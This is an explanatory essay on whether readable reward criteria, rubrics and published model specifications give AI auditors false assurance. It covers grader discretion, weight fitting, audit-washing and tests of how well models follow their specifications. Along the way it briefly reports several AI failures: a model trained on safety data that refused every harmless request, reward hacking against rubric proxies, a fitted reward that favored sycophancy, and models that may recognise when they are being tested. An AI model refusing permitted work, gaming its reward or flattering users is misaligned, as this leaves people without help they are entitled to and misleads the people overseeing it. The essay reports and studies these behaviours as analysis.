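# Do readable reward criteria give auditors of AI systems false assurance?

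## How a written rule becomes a training reward

Reward criteria are the standards a developer uses to score a language model's replies during training. In early chatbots, these standards were mostly implicit in a neural network trained on people's preferences, so nobody could read them. Developers now write many of them in ordinary language, such as "the refusal should not be judgmental", and have a second language model check each reply against the list. How much an outsider can infer from a published list about what the model learned to do depends on the steps that turn each written criterion into the number the training algorithm receives, so readers may think they know more than they do.

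### Rewards and learned reward models

A language model first learns to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, some procedure gives each reply a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make replies with higher rewards more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only measure of a reply's quality, so training treats two replies with equal rewards as equally good, even if a reader would prefer one of them.

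For mathematics and code, a program can compute the reward by checking the answer or running tests, but no program can check whether a refusal is kind. Developers have usually handled such qualities with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare replies and mark the ones they prefer, and developers train a neural network, called a learned reward model, to predict those choices. The model outputs one score per reply, without an explanation.

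*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes problems OpenAI had with human preference labels. Annotators with loose instructions fell back on their own habits. Some favored replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Labels also become outdated when the developer changes its safety policy, because they still reflect the old one.

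Faults can also stay hidden until training ends. One of the team's models, trained on human safety data, refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The team traced this to the comparison data, where only a third of the examples for harmless requests included a refusal as a bad reply. As a result, the learned reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The safety data made up about 1% of the reward model's training set.

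A written rule avoids some of this trouble, since a developer can change it without collecting new comparisons. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had used written principles since 2022, but in 2024 Mu and colleagues objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" gives the model applying it a great deal of discretion where the criteria are vague or conflict. They wanted narrower rules that would give the model little discretion.

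### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Rule-based rewards are an early and unusually well documented case of written criteria being used directly in a reward. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company began using them in its models with the launch of GPT-4.

The process starts with a policy that sorts requests into categories and assigns each category a type of reply. The experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for someone who mentions self-harm, acknowledges the person's feelings before declining. The model should comply with everything else, including harmless requests that sound alarming.

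The team then broke the policy into 21 yes/no statements about a reply, called propositions, such as "it contains an apology", "it criticizes the user's values" and "it contains disallowed content". Language models had proved more accurate at answering one narrow question than at rating a reply against a whole policy. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such criteria atomic, because the evaluator answers "whether" rather than "how much". The same proposition can count for or against a reply, depending on the type of refusal. For example, a soft refusal must urge the user to seek professional help, but doing so in a hard refusal is a flaw.

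A grader, the language model used to judge whether a reply meets a written criterion, then evaluates each proposition separately. The classification prompt for each proposition contains a description of the policy and an instruction to answer only yes or no. The reward uses the probability the grader assigns to "yes", say 0.95, rather than the answer itself. This probability is a feature, written φ. A few other features combine propositions. For instance, the probability that a reply is "ideal" is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and normalizing across five classes of reply. A prompt that should receive a hard refusal has 20 features in all.

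Researchers tuned the classification prompts by hand against 518 replies they had labeled. They called the choice of grader "highly impactful" and used a model trained only to be helpful, because it was more precise at spotting disallowed content.

Each feature φ_i gets a weight w_i, and the total reward for a reply is

R_tot = R_rm + w_1·φ_1 + w_2·φ_2 + … + w_N·φ_N

or R_rm plus the sum of w_i times φ_i. The sum is the rule-based part. R_rm is the score from a learned reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human judgments of helpfulness. So the readable rules are an addition to a term that nobody can read, and that term stays in force on the very prompts the rules were written for. When the team removed R_rm from the safety prompts as a test, the model refused harmless requests slightly more often.

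R_rm also shapes the weights. The team did not choose these by asking how bad each breach was. They generated four replies per prompt in a known order of merit (one ideal, two flawed, one with disallowed content) and fitted the weights to reproduce that order. For each pair the fitting procedure minimizes

max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse) − R_tot(better))

which is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. Since R_tot includes R_rm, a fitted weight records how hard the rule must push against that particular learned reward model to get the order right. Refit the weights with another R_rm and the same rules will generally come out with different ones. An outsider who saw a weight of −3 on judgmental language could not conclude that the developer minds it three times as much as something weighted −1.

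A side experiment by Mu and colleagues shows how much the weights matter. They set the weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal reply down to −1 for disallowed content, and trained a medium-sized model. When a hard refusal was the right response, 2.9% of the model's replies had the ideal style. When they multiplied every weight by ten and kept the same rules and grader, that share rose to 67.5%. This scaling cannot change how the rules alone rank replies, but it gives the rules more influence relative to the rest of the training signal, especially R_rm.

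### Rubrics as rewards

Outside safety, the common form is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring a reply, often written afresh for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions. A stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question. The model in training then produced 16 replies, and a grader marked every criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

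r = (w_1·c_1 + … + w_k·c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

In one scheme, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, a reply that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall but misses the other two earns 1.9 out of 2.9, or about 0.66. Some versions give bad properties negative weights and credit the reply for not having them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this version and calls the resulting number a proxy objective, a stand-in for the quality the developer wants. Reward hacking means raising that number without improving the quality, or while making it worse.

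Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the entire rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. The grader then weighs the criteria internally, so there is no formula to inspect. This method gave the strongest results overall. They found the fixed weighted sum easier to interpret but sometimes brittle, so a developer who cares mostly about performance has some reason to prefer the less readable method.

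By 2026 rubric rewards were in use beyond research prototypes. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production systems whose developers build rubric-like criteria into training or data preparation, though they note that the documentation is often only partial. DeepSeek went further than OpenAI had in 2024, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to verify, it replaced the learned reward model, which outputs a bare score, with rubric-guided data and a grader that reasons about each reply. This removes one unreadable term from the reward. But the grader is the same network as the model being trained, and DeepSeek trains its judging along with its other abilities, whereas OpenAI described its own grader as a fixed language model. The grader's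 interpretation of a rubric can therefore change during training even if the rubric's wording stays the same.

### Two replies, one set of rules

An invented example shows how little has to change. Suppose the policy calls for a refusal and the reward has two rules: +2 if the reply refuses and −3 if it is judgmental. Reply A is fluent and considerate, but some readers would find its last line preachy. Reply B is plainer.

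| | R_rm | φ for "refuses" (weight +2) | φ for "judgmental" (weight −3) | R_tot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.60 |
| Reply B | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 2.64 |
| Reply A, different grader | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 2.84 |

With the first grader, B wins by 0.04 and training favors the plain refusal. A different grader, using the same rules and weights, might not treat A's last line as a fault and might give A 0.02 for "judgmental", while scoring B as before. A would then win by 2.84 to 2.64, and training would favor the preachy ending.

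Other hidden quantities can also change which reply wins. With the first grader and a penalty of 2 instead of 3, A wins by 2.70 to 2.66. With the same grader and the original penalty, A wins by 2.65 to 2.64 if the learned reward model scores it slightly higher, at 1.05. One such close result hardly matters, and random errors partly cancel over thousands of replies. A grader that is always lenient about the same kind of sentence matters more, because its leniency affects the model's training repeatedly.

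The example also does not show that the second grader is wrong, because the rule's wording does not determine whether A's last line is judgmental. It may not be, in which case the first grader was penalizing a good reply.

### From public text to trained behavior

In practice, the chain involves more than two rules and a grader. It usually begins with a behavior specification, a public document in which a developer describes how its model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

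| Layer | What it contains | Can an outsider usually read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior specification | Intended behavior, in general terms with some examples | Yes, where the developer publishes one |
| Internal policy | Finer rules on which requests get which kind of reply | Rarely in full |
| Scorable criteria | Propositions or rubric items | Sometimes, mostly in research papers |
| Grader | The model, its prompts and its verdict on each reply | Rarely |
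| Weights | How much each criterion counts | Rarely |
| Other reward terms | Learned reward models, penalties on length | Rarely |
| Training run | The prompts, their proportions, the algorithm | In outline |
| Trained behavior | What the model writes | Yes, by sampling replies |

An outsider can see the two ends of this chain but little of the middle. Research papers are the main exception. Mu and colleagues released their propositions, classification prompts and code, but these were for an example policy that, they note, does not reflect any real one. Papers on rubric rewards tend to say little about the grader. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), they consistently treat it as a fixed implementation detail, usually a single model. More broadly, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on many kinds of disclosure, reported that the average fell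 from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque areas.

Developers do not present the top layer as a description of the others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says it targets behavior up to three months ahead of what the models do. The document also explains why production models fall short of the Spec. Training lags behind revisions of the text, sometimes teaches behavior that conflicts with it, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

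Each step from the public text to the reward involves choices that the text leaves open. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned Claude's constitution into 329 criteria that a grader could score, and another team would surely have drawn up a different list. The text can also influence the reward without going through a grader. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies, and does not describe the document as a scoring sheet. The mix of prompts matters too. Mu and colleagues found that, under the same rules, changing the ratio of requests the model should refuse to those it should answer moved the model along the trade-off between safety and needless refusal.

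The enforced standard is what all the layers together reward. It may match the written criteria closely or loosely, and you cannot tell which by reading the criteria.

### Auditors and false assurance

Here, an auditor is anyone independent of the training team who assesses whether a model or its training meets a stated claim, such as a contracted evaluator, regulator, academic or journalist. Assurance is the confidence that the assessment gives the auditor and the people who rely on it. Assurance is false when confidence in the model's behavior exceeds what the auditor's evidence supports. This can happen even when the model behaves well. An auditor who reads "refusals should not be judgmental" and certifies on that basis that training discourages judgmental refusals gives false assurance even if the claim is true, because the evidence would have looked the same under either grader in the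 example.

Readable criteria give false assurance if they raise auditors' confidence by more than they improve auditors' evidence. One view is that they do, because the text is the easiest part of the reward to publish and the most reassuring to read, so auditors place trust in it that only the hidden parts could justify. The other view is that an auditor with a learned reward model and no text has no written standard to hold the developer to, while even a partly readable reward lets outsiders identify a breach, test a claim and ask for a correction.

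## The case that readable criteria mislead auditors

The argument that readable criteria mislead auditors borrows from political theory, accounting and law as well as from machine learning. It has four premises:

1. Auditors can read the criteria but can rarely examine the grader, the weights or the other reward terms.
2. Graders have discretion where criteria are vague or conflict, and their use of it largely fixes the enforced standard.
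3. Reading the criteria raises auditors' confidence by more than the text justifies.
4. Confident auditors do fewer of the deeper checks that could have corrected them.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that readable criteria give auditors false assurance. Premise 4 makes the stronger claim that auditors would do better without the criteria because they would then look harder. Someone who rejects only premise 4 should want developers to keep publishing criteria and auditors to put less trust in them.

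Each premise is at least partly empirical. Premise 1 is about what developers disclose. It mostly holds for now, though a developer could make it false by opening its grader to inspection. Premise 2 is partly conceptual, since no rule can settle every question about its own application, but only measurement can show how often a grader's judgment changes the reward. Premise 3 compares how much the text should raise confidence with how much it does. The first is a matter of probability, and the second requires experiments on people. Premise 4 is about how auditors and institutions spend their effort. The opposite could be true if a text leads auditors to check more by giving them something definite to check.

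### Why written rules need judgment

*Seeing Like a State*, by the political scientist James C. Scott, tries to explain why large state schemes such as Soviet collective farming failed so badly. It starts with legibility, which means that officials can survey and manage a society from the center. Early modern states knew little about their subjects, so they introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers, which made people easier to tax and conscript. Scott compares these devices to abridged maps, which show only what interests the official.

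The book's model case is the forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed from about 1765 to 1800, which treated a forest mainly as a yearly quantity of timber. Their accounts left out villagers' uses of the forest for grazing, fodder and medicine. Foresters then remade the forests to match the accounts, planting trees of one species and one age in regular rows. Severe ecological damage followed, and foresters eventually had to try to restore some of the old variety.

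Scott calls such schemes thin simplifications. They leave out mētis, a Greek word for the practical knowledge that people gain only by doing a thing. A ship's captain who knows navigation in general still hands over to a local pilot to enter a harbor, because the pilot knows that harbor's currents and sandbars. Factories depend on this kind of knowledge too. When employees work to rule, following every regulation to the letter and doing only what their job descriptions require, production slows to a crawl. During a long dispute at the equipment maker Caterpillar, workers went back to the engineers' official procedures and dropped the quicker methods they had devised themselves.

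Reward criteria depend on unwritten judgment in the same way. A rule such as "acknowledges the user's feelings" works only if the grader can tell a real acknowledgment from a stock phrase. If the grader accepted any reply containing "I understand how you feel", the model would learn to put that sentence everywhere. Developers therefore need graders that exercise judgment the published rule can't contain. OpenAI's narrow propositions reduce the need for such judgment but don't remove it.

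Scott's account of the harm applies less well to reward training. The states in the book imposed simple categories on farmers who knew more about their land than the planners did, and the schemes failed because they pushed that knowledge aside. In reward training, the developer writes the criteria and arranges their enforcement, while the grader supplies the tacit judgment. The result need not be rigid, and training can produce a good model even when the criteria describe that training badly. The harm to expect is that auditors, and the people who rely on them, will trust the criteria when they shouldn't.

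An auditor's position also differs from that of the officials Scott describes, who made maps for their own use and had the power to act on them. The auditor gets the reward criteria from the organization being audited, so the criteria are more like a company prospectus than a land register.

One of Scott's observations does apply to training. A land register with the force of law changes who owns what as well as recording it, because people's rights come to follow its categories. Training likewise changes a model's replies, though to fit the grader's verdicts rather than the wording of the criteria. The kind of harm Scott describes could still occur if a crude rubric penalized good replies that its writers had not foreseen. A readable rubric would help in that case, since an auditor can often see that a rule is crude by reading it.

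Scott calls state simplifications vital to welfare and freedom, so the book is not a general case against written standards. He thinks simplifications lead to full-scale disaster only when combined with an overconfident faith in planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. He also concedes that practical knowledge often goes along with domination and exclusion. A grader's judgment therefore doesn't deserve deference just because it is unwritten.

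### How much discretion a list of principles leaves

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much discretion principles leave to whoever applies them. They define alignment discretion as the latitude annotators, human or model, have in deciding which of two replies is better. The idea comes from legal theory, in which judges need discretion when principles conflict or fail to settle a case.

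The method starts with two replies to the same prompt and a list of principles. For each principle, an "oracle" decides which reply follows it better, or that neither does. Every pair of replies then falls into one of three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors a reply, and no principle favors the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favor different replies.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either reply.

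When there is consensus on the better reply, annotators need no discretion. If an annotator picks the other reply, the paper counts the choice as arbitrary. An annotator's arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs on which they choose arbitrarily, excluding pairs on which they have no preference.

The team infers an annotator's priorities from cases where principles conflict. If an annotator usually sides with "avoid harm" when it clashes with "be helpful", then "avoid harm" gets a higher weight, much as a chess player's rating rises with wins. The team fits a weight w to each principle so that σ(w_c − w_d) is as close as possible to the observed frequency of siding with principle c over principle d, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A discrepancy score then compares two annotators' rankings of the principles, from 0% for the same order to 100%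 for the reverse.

The team applied these measures to two public datasets of human judgments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The principles were 21 statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project to draft principles with user input. GPT-4o served as the oracle. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy from people, HH | Discrepancy from people, PKU |
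|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (overall preference) | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before training on the reward | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B before training on the reward | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
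| Mistral-7B after | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

On the Anthropic data, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to being helpful or protecting free speech. No principle won every conflict. Reward models trained on people's choices ranked the principles in a fairly similar order. But language models trained with those reward models did not move toward the human ranking. All four of their discrepancy scores rose slightly, though by less than the margin of error. So even an auditor who knew the reward model's priorities could not have inferred the trained model's priorities from them.

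These figures have limits. The annotators never saw the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let these crowdworkers follow their own intuitions about harm. The 28.9% therefore measures how far their choices depart from principles that someone else applied afterwards, not how often they broke instructions. GPT-4o made all the judgments about individual principles, so some of the apparent arbitrariness is presumably GPT-4o's error. Its own score as an annotator was below 1%, but this mostly shows that it agrees with itself. The team also measured the models' priorities by asking them to choose between two replies, and a model may have different priorities when it judges replies than when it writes them.

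For premise 2, the study is good evidence that a list of general principles leaves a lot open to interpretation. It is much weaker evidence that a grader with a specific criterion in its prompt will depart from it. Rubric rewards also handle conflicts between criteria differently, by using weights to combine the grader's yes/no decisions into a score. The grader still makes those decisions, but much of the discretion that Buyl and colleagues found in conflicts passes to whoever sets the weights, which doesn't help an auditor if the weights are secret.

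Better drafting has limits too. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer pairs without guidance but probably creates more conflicts between principles. Making principles more specific can reduce conflict, but it may leave more pairs that no principle covers. Courts face the same problem, but they build up precedents case by case, and later courts can correct them. An annotator usually records only a label, and a trained model can repeat the effects of that choice across millions of conversations before anyone reviews it.

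### How little publication proves

Even if the grader's discretion matters a great deal, a published criterion could still be good evidence about training, depending on who publishes it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer is compliant, meaning that its training discourages judgmental refusals. The figures in this example are invented.

Before seeing anything, the auditor puts the chance of compliance at 50%. Among compliant developers, 95% would publish a criterion against judgmental refusals. So would 80% of non-compliant ones, since publishing is cheap and customers expect it. The auditor then finds that this developer has published the criterion. By Bayes' rule, the probability of compliance becomes

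0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

In a group of 200 developers, half of them compliant, 95 compliant and 80 non-compliant developers would publish readable criteria. A developer that publishes them therefore has about a 54% chance of being compliant (95 out of 175), only four percentage points higher than before. An auditor who came away 80% confident would be about 26 points more confident than the evidence supports, even if the developer wrote every word sincerely.

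The strength of the evidence from publication depends on the ratio of the two publication rates, which in this example is 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.19. Suppose the auditor also re-scores a sample of the grader's verdicts, and that compliant developers pass this check 90% of the time and non-compliant ones 30%. The ratio for this check is 3, and a pass raises the probability that the developer is compliant from 54% to about 78%. An auditor who skips the check because the published criteria looked good therefore gives up far more evidence than the criteria provided.

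The absence of a published criterion would be more informative than its presence. Only 5 compliant developers would publish nothing, against 20 non-compliant ones, so an auditor who found no criterion should lower the probability of compliance to 20%. With these numbers, an auditor has good reason to demand a criterion, but its publication is only weak evidence of compliance.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers an explanation for why so many non-compliant developers might publish, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. Organizations often adopt formal rules because society expects them to, and doing so brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. To keep that legitimacy, they can then loosen their internal coordination and control, which opens a gap between the formal structure and daily work. Sociologists call this decoupling. At an AI company,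 a policy team might write a careful specification while a training team under deadline tunes a grader that nobody compares with it. Each team could believe that the other was keeping the grader consistent with the specification.

Reward criteria are harder to separate from practice than a mission statement is, because developers often put the criteria's wording in the grader's prompt. The wording then has some effect on the reward, though other parts of the reward can outweigh it.

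The 80% figure also depends on the risk of getting caught. If outsiders could easily expose a mismatch between text and training, fewer non-compliant developers would publish. If only 20% of them did, publication would raise the probability of compliance from 50% to about 83%, and an auditor who was 80% confident after reading the criteria would have no false assurance. Premise 3 therefore needs an estimate of how often developers publish criteria they don't enforce, and nobody has a good one. Specific criteria should give less false assurance than vague ones, since anyone who samples a model's replies can find violations of a specific rule, while almost any reply is compatible with "be respectful".

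### When auditors check the rules instead of the behavior

Premise 4, that confidence displaces deeper checks, draws on the study of auditing. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) traces the spread of audits to political demands for accountability and control. Organizations responded by formalizing their work so that it could be audited, and their internal control systems took on a public role. Auditors could then check those systems instead of the work itself. For example, they could confirm that a hospital holds safety meetings and keeps minutes without finding out whether its wards are safe. Power doubts that audits can provide the assurance people expect, and argues that they often have harmful side effects on the organizations being audited.

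An auditor of a language model could easily check only that the developer has a specification, that each rubric item corresponds to a passage in it, and that somebody approved the latest version. All of this could be true even if the grader failed to penalize preachy refusals.

In an earlier article for The Independent, the accounting scholar Power accepted that business and the public sector need strict and often very demanding audits, because fraud and waste tend to grow without them. But Power complained that Britain had extended a narrow idea of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face accountability.

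Goodman and Trehu (2022) warn in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* that AI auditing could turn into audit-washing unless auditors become more independent and people agree on what an audit is. The term, modeled on "greenwashing", describes a company claiming credit for an audit without doing the work that would make it meaningful. Buyl and colleagues use "alignment-washing" for the similar risk that an alignment process creates a false sense of ethical compliance.

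*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, the German Marshall Fund's policy edition of Goodman and Trehu's paper, gives several cases, of which the one about Google is most like a check against written reward criteria. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment. This assessment compares the company with its own goals, while a full audit would use a third party's standard. One assessment that Google submitted suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against the company during the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had violated federal wiretapping laws. An auditor who compares a developer's training only with the developer's own specification has the same problem, because the developer can pass by setting easy goals.

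Audits can also lack independence or public access. HireVue, which sells AI tools for hiring, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the scope of their work, and people had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the result on the company's website.

Facebook's civil rights audit, which ended with an 89-page report in 2020, failed in another way. The auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights", so the report is unlikely to have given anyone false assurance, but they had no way to make the company act. The German Marshall Fund paper treats this as a case where the risk of audit-washing remains. However, finding faults without being able to get them fixed is a different failure from false assurance, and better evidence would not have prevented it.

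Published criteria provide even less assurance than these audits, since publication doesn't require any independent person to examine anything. They can displace deeper checks only if people treat disclosure as an audit. Goodman and Trehu observe that discussions of audits often blur into discussions of transparency. When Elon Musk promised to make Twitter's algorithm open source if he owned the platform, critics replied that code alone would not make the algorithm understandable or accountable. A rubric published without its grader reveals less about the reward than that code would have revealed about the ranking, because the code was what ranked the posts.

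*Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 essay in ICLR Blogposts, makes the displacement claim most bluntly. It argues that a finished audit becomes a defense against further scrutiny, because regulators may conclude that they need not investigate and the company can point to the report when critics complain. This is plausible, but neither the essay nor the cases from Goodman and Trehu provide data on what regulators did after reading audits. Showing displacement would require comparing similar companies with and without the reassuring document and counting the checks that followed. The Google case even suggests the opposite, since courts ruled against the company in the same period for which its assessment indicated perfect compliance.

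## The case that partly readable criteria still improve accountability

Publishing reward criteria can make a developer easier to hold to account even if graders have discretion, publication proves little about training, and the text doesn't determine what the model does. Suppose a developer publishes the rule "refusals should not be judgmental", and its chatbot ends a refusal with a lecture on the user's morals. The user can call the lecture a breach, and the developer can't easily answer that it wanted the model to lecture. An outsider can write 500 prompts that call for a refusal and count the lectures. If there are many, engineers know to check first how graders applied that rule and how much weight it had.

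The relevant comparison is with an auditor who has no written criteria. That auditor can also sample replies and object to any lecturing in them, but only by a standard the developer never accepted.

### Why developers publish

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says the first draft was meant to let people "understand and discuss the practical choices involved in shaping model behavior". In 2026 OpenAI also called the Spec an accountability tool, because readers can use it to judge whether a model's behavior is "a bug or a feature". Anthropic gives nearly the same reason for publishing its constitution, which "lets people understand which of Claude's behaviors are intended versus unintended". Both companies offer these documents as standards and warn that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so a reader who takes them as descriptions of actual behavior has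 ignored that warning.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary from the time of the first draft, argues that publishing a specification helps even if it is bad, because critics then know what to ask the company to change. OpenAI has since compared the views of members of the public with rankings that GPT-5 Thinking produced by applying the Spec. People agreed with the rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals to change the text.

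However, Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organization GovAI, that specifications are likely to bring these benefits only if the public has evidence that models follow them. Otherwise, people may trust models that don't follow their specifications, and a developer can respond to criticism by editing the document without changing the model. Chan wants developers to report test results for every behavior in the specification, measure adherence after release and keep a public record of serious violations.

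Chan also notes that such reporting could make the documents worse, because a developer under pressure to show adherence might write vaguer rules or leave out the hard ones. Anthropic has already replaced a list of standalone principles with a less specific text that explains its reasoning at length, but it did so because it thinks models generalize better when they understand why a rule exists. It concedes that specific rules can make behavior "more predictable, transparent, and testable" and keeps a few for the highest stakes. The accountability argument works well for those few rules but much less well for a request that Claude be wise.

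### Testing models against their own specifications

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) carried out what they describe as the first systematic audit of models against their developers' published specifications. They set a deliberately low bar, which they call three-way consistency: a developer's model should satisfy the developer's specification, as judged by the developer's own model. Because the companies' own models do the grading, a company can't blame a poor result on a rival's grader.

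The team took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, an older Google DeepMind chatbot. GPT-4.1 generated test prompts, and the team kept 20 for each statement, or 2,360 in all. A judge model decided whether each reply complied, using the statement and examples of good and bad replies. Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Google's figure is the hardest to interpret because, as Chan points out, it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to Google's models.

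The team chose prompts that would produce both compliant and non-compliant replies, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The result for OpenAI doesn't mean that a quarter of users' conversations contain a breach.

The results for single statements are more informative. One statement in OpenAI's specification is that refusals should be about one sentence long and not preachy. Claude models followed the specification well overall but did badly on this statement, because many of their refusals were long and included commentary. Such replies would be a breach if they came from an OpenAI model, but not from Claude, because Anthropic hadn't promised short refusals.

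Another statement was itself faulty. OpenAI's text on preventing imminent harm told the model to give a disclaimer and generic advice "without detailing what the advice should be used for", so judges marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues found the problem by reading the judges' explanations. Anyone who looked only at the low scores would have concluded that the models were dangerous, not that the statement was badly worded.

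*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such faults on a larger scale, using more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where twelve models' responses differed sharply. Outsiders can therefore use these differences to find passages in a specification that are contradictory or too vague.

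More recent models violate their developers' written principles less often. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then tested models in long adversarial conversations. Violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Violations of OpenAI's Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2.

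OpenAI's own test gives GPT-4o a much worse result than the outside audit does. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied on 72% of 596 prompts, while GPT-5 Thinking complied on 89%. The two tests use different prompts and thresholds. OpenAI counts a reply as compliant only if it scores at least 6 out of 7, whereas the outside audit counts violations that a second check confirms. A public text lets several people measure the same thing, but they still have to agree on what counts as a failure.

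All these tests measure behavior, so finding out what training rewards requires examining the reward itself. The adversarial audit, for example, could not show whether the improvement came from training on the specifications, from better training in general or from models recognizing that they were being tested.

### An error that readable weights exposed

Gaebler and colleagues did this for a reward that they built themselves from Claude's constitution. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the 329 criteria, each with a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale and notes for the grader. The team then revised them so that each covered one behavior and a higher score always meant more of it. For example, a single scale for political balance could not distinguish a reply that argues both sides from one that argues neither, so they split the item into two, one for how fully a reply argues the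 left-leaning position and one for the right-leaning position.

The researchers trained three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, so the results don't show how Anthropic trains Claude. Most of the criteria hardly ever distinguished one reply from another in these experiments. The researchers kept 89 active, which were those that varied at least as much as a yes/no item that applies 10% of the time, plus any they planned to adjust.

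The weights came from the models' own preferences. Each model read the full constitution and picked the best of several replies, then the best of those left, until it had ranked them all. The same model also scored every reply on the active criteria. The reward r is again a weighted sum of these scores, and the fitted model assumes that the chance of picking reply y from those still available is

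exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r) over the available replies)

The team chose the weights that made the observed rankings most likely.

The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, so the reward favored replies with judgments slanted toward the user's opinion, even though the constitution explicitly discourages this and was in Gemma's prompt when it ranked the replies. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The same text therefore produced three different incentives, and nobody could have predicted from reading it which incentive each model would produce.

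A fitted weight measures the effect of one criterion with the other 88 held constant, and if two criteria tend to rise together, the sign of either can mislead. The weight is therefore not proof by itself, and the correction is the more important result. The team added a penalty for sycophancy, used the new reward to pick one reply per prompt from a fixed set, and trained the models on those replies. They then asked each model to rate a text out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also narrowed for written arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic reply a lower sycophancy score.

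The team also tried ruling out such errors in advance by requiring weights on undesirable behaviors to be zero or negative and weights on desirable ones to be zero or positive. The preference data could then determine how much each criterion mattered but not reverse its direction. The results were similar.

A second experiment tested whether a rubric would pass on a known bias. A model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person whose name and pronouns suggested a man or a woman. Women held at least 90% of positions in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. The researchers flipped a growing share of the preferences that went against the stereotype, until every preference in the data was stereotyped. Conventional learned reward models passed the bias on to the models trained with them, and it spread to film recommendations. With rubric rewards, the share of stereotyped recommendations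 barely changed.

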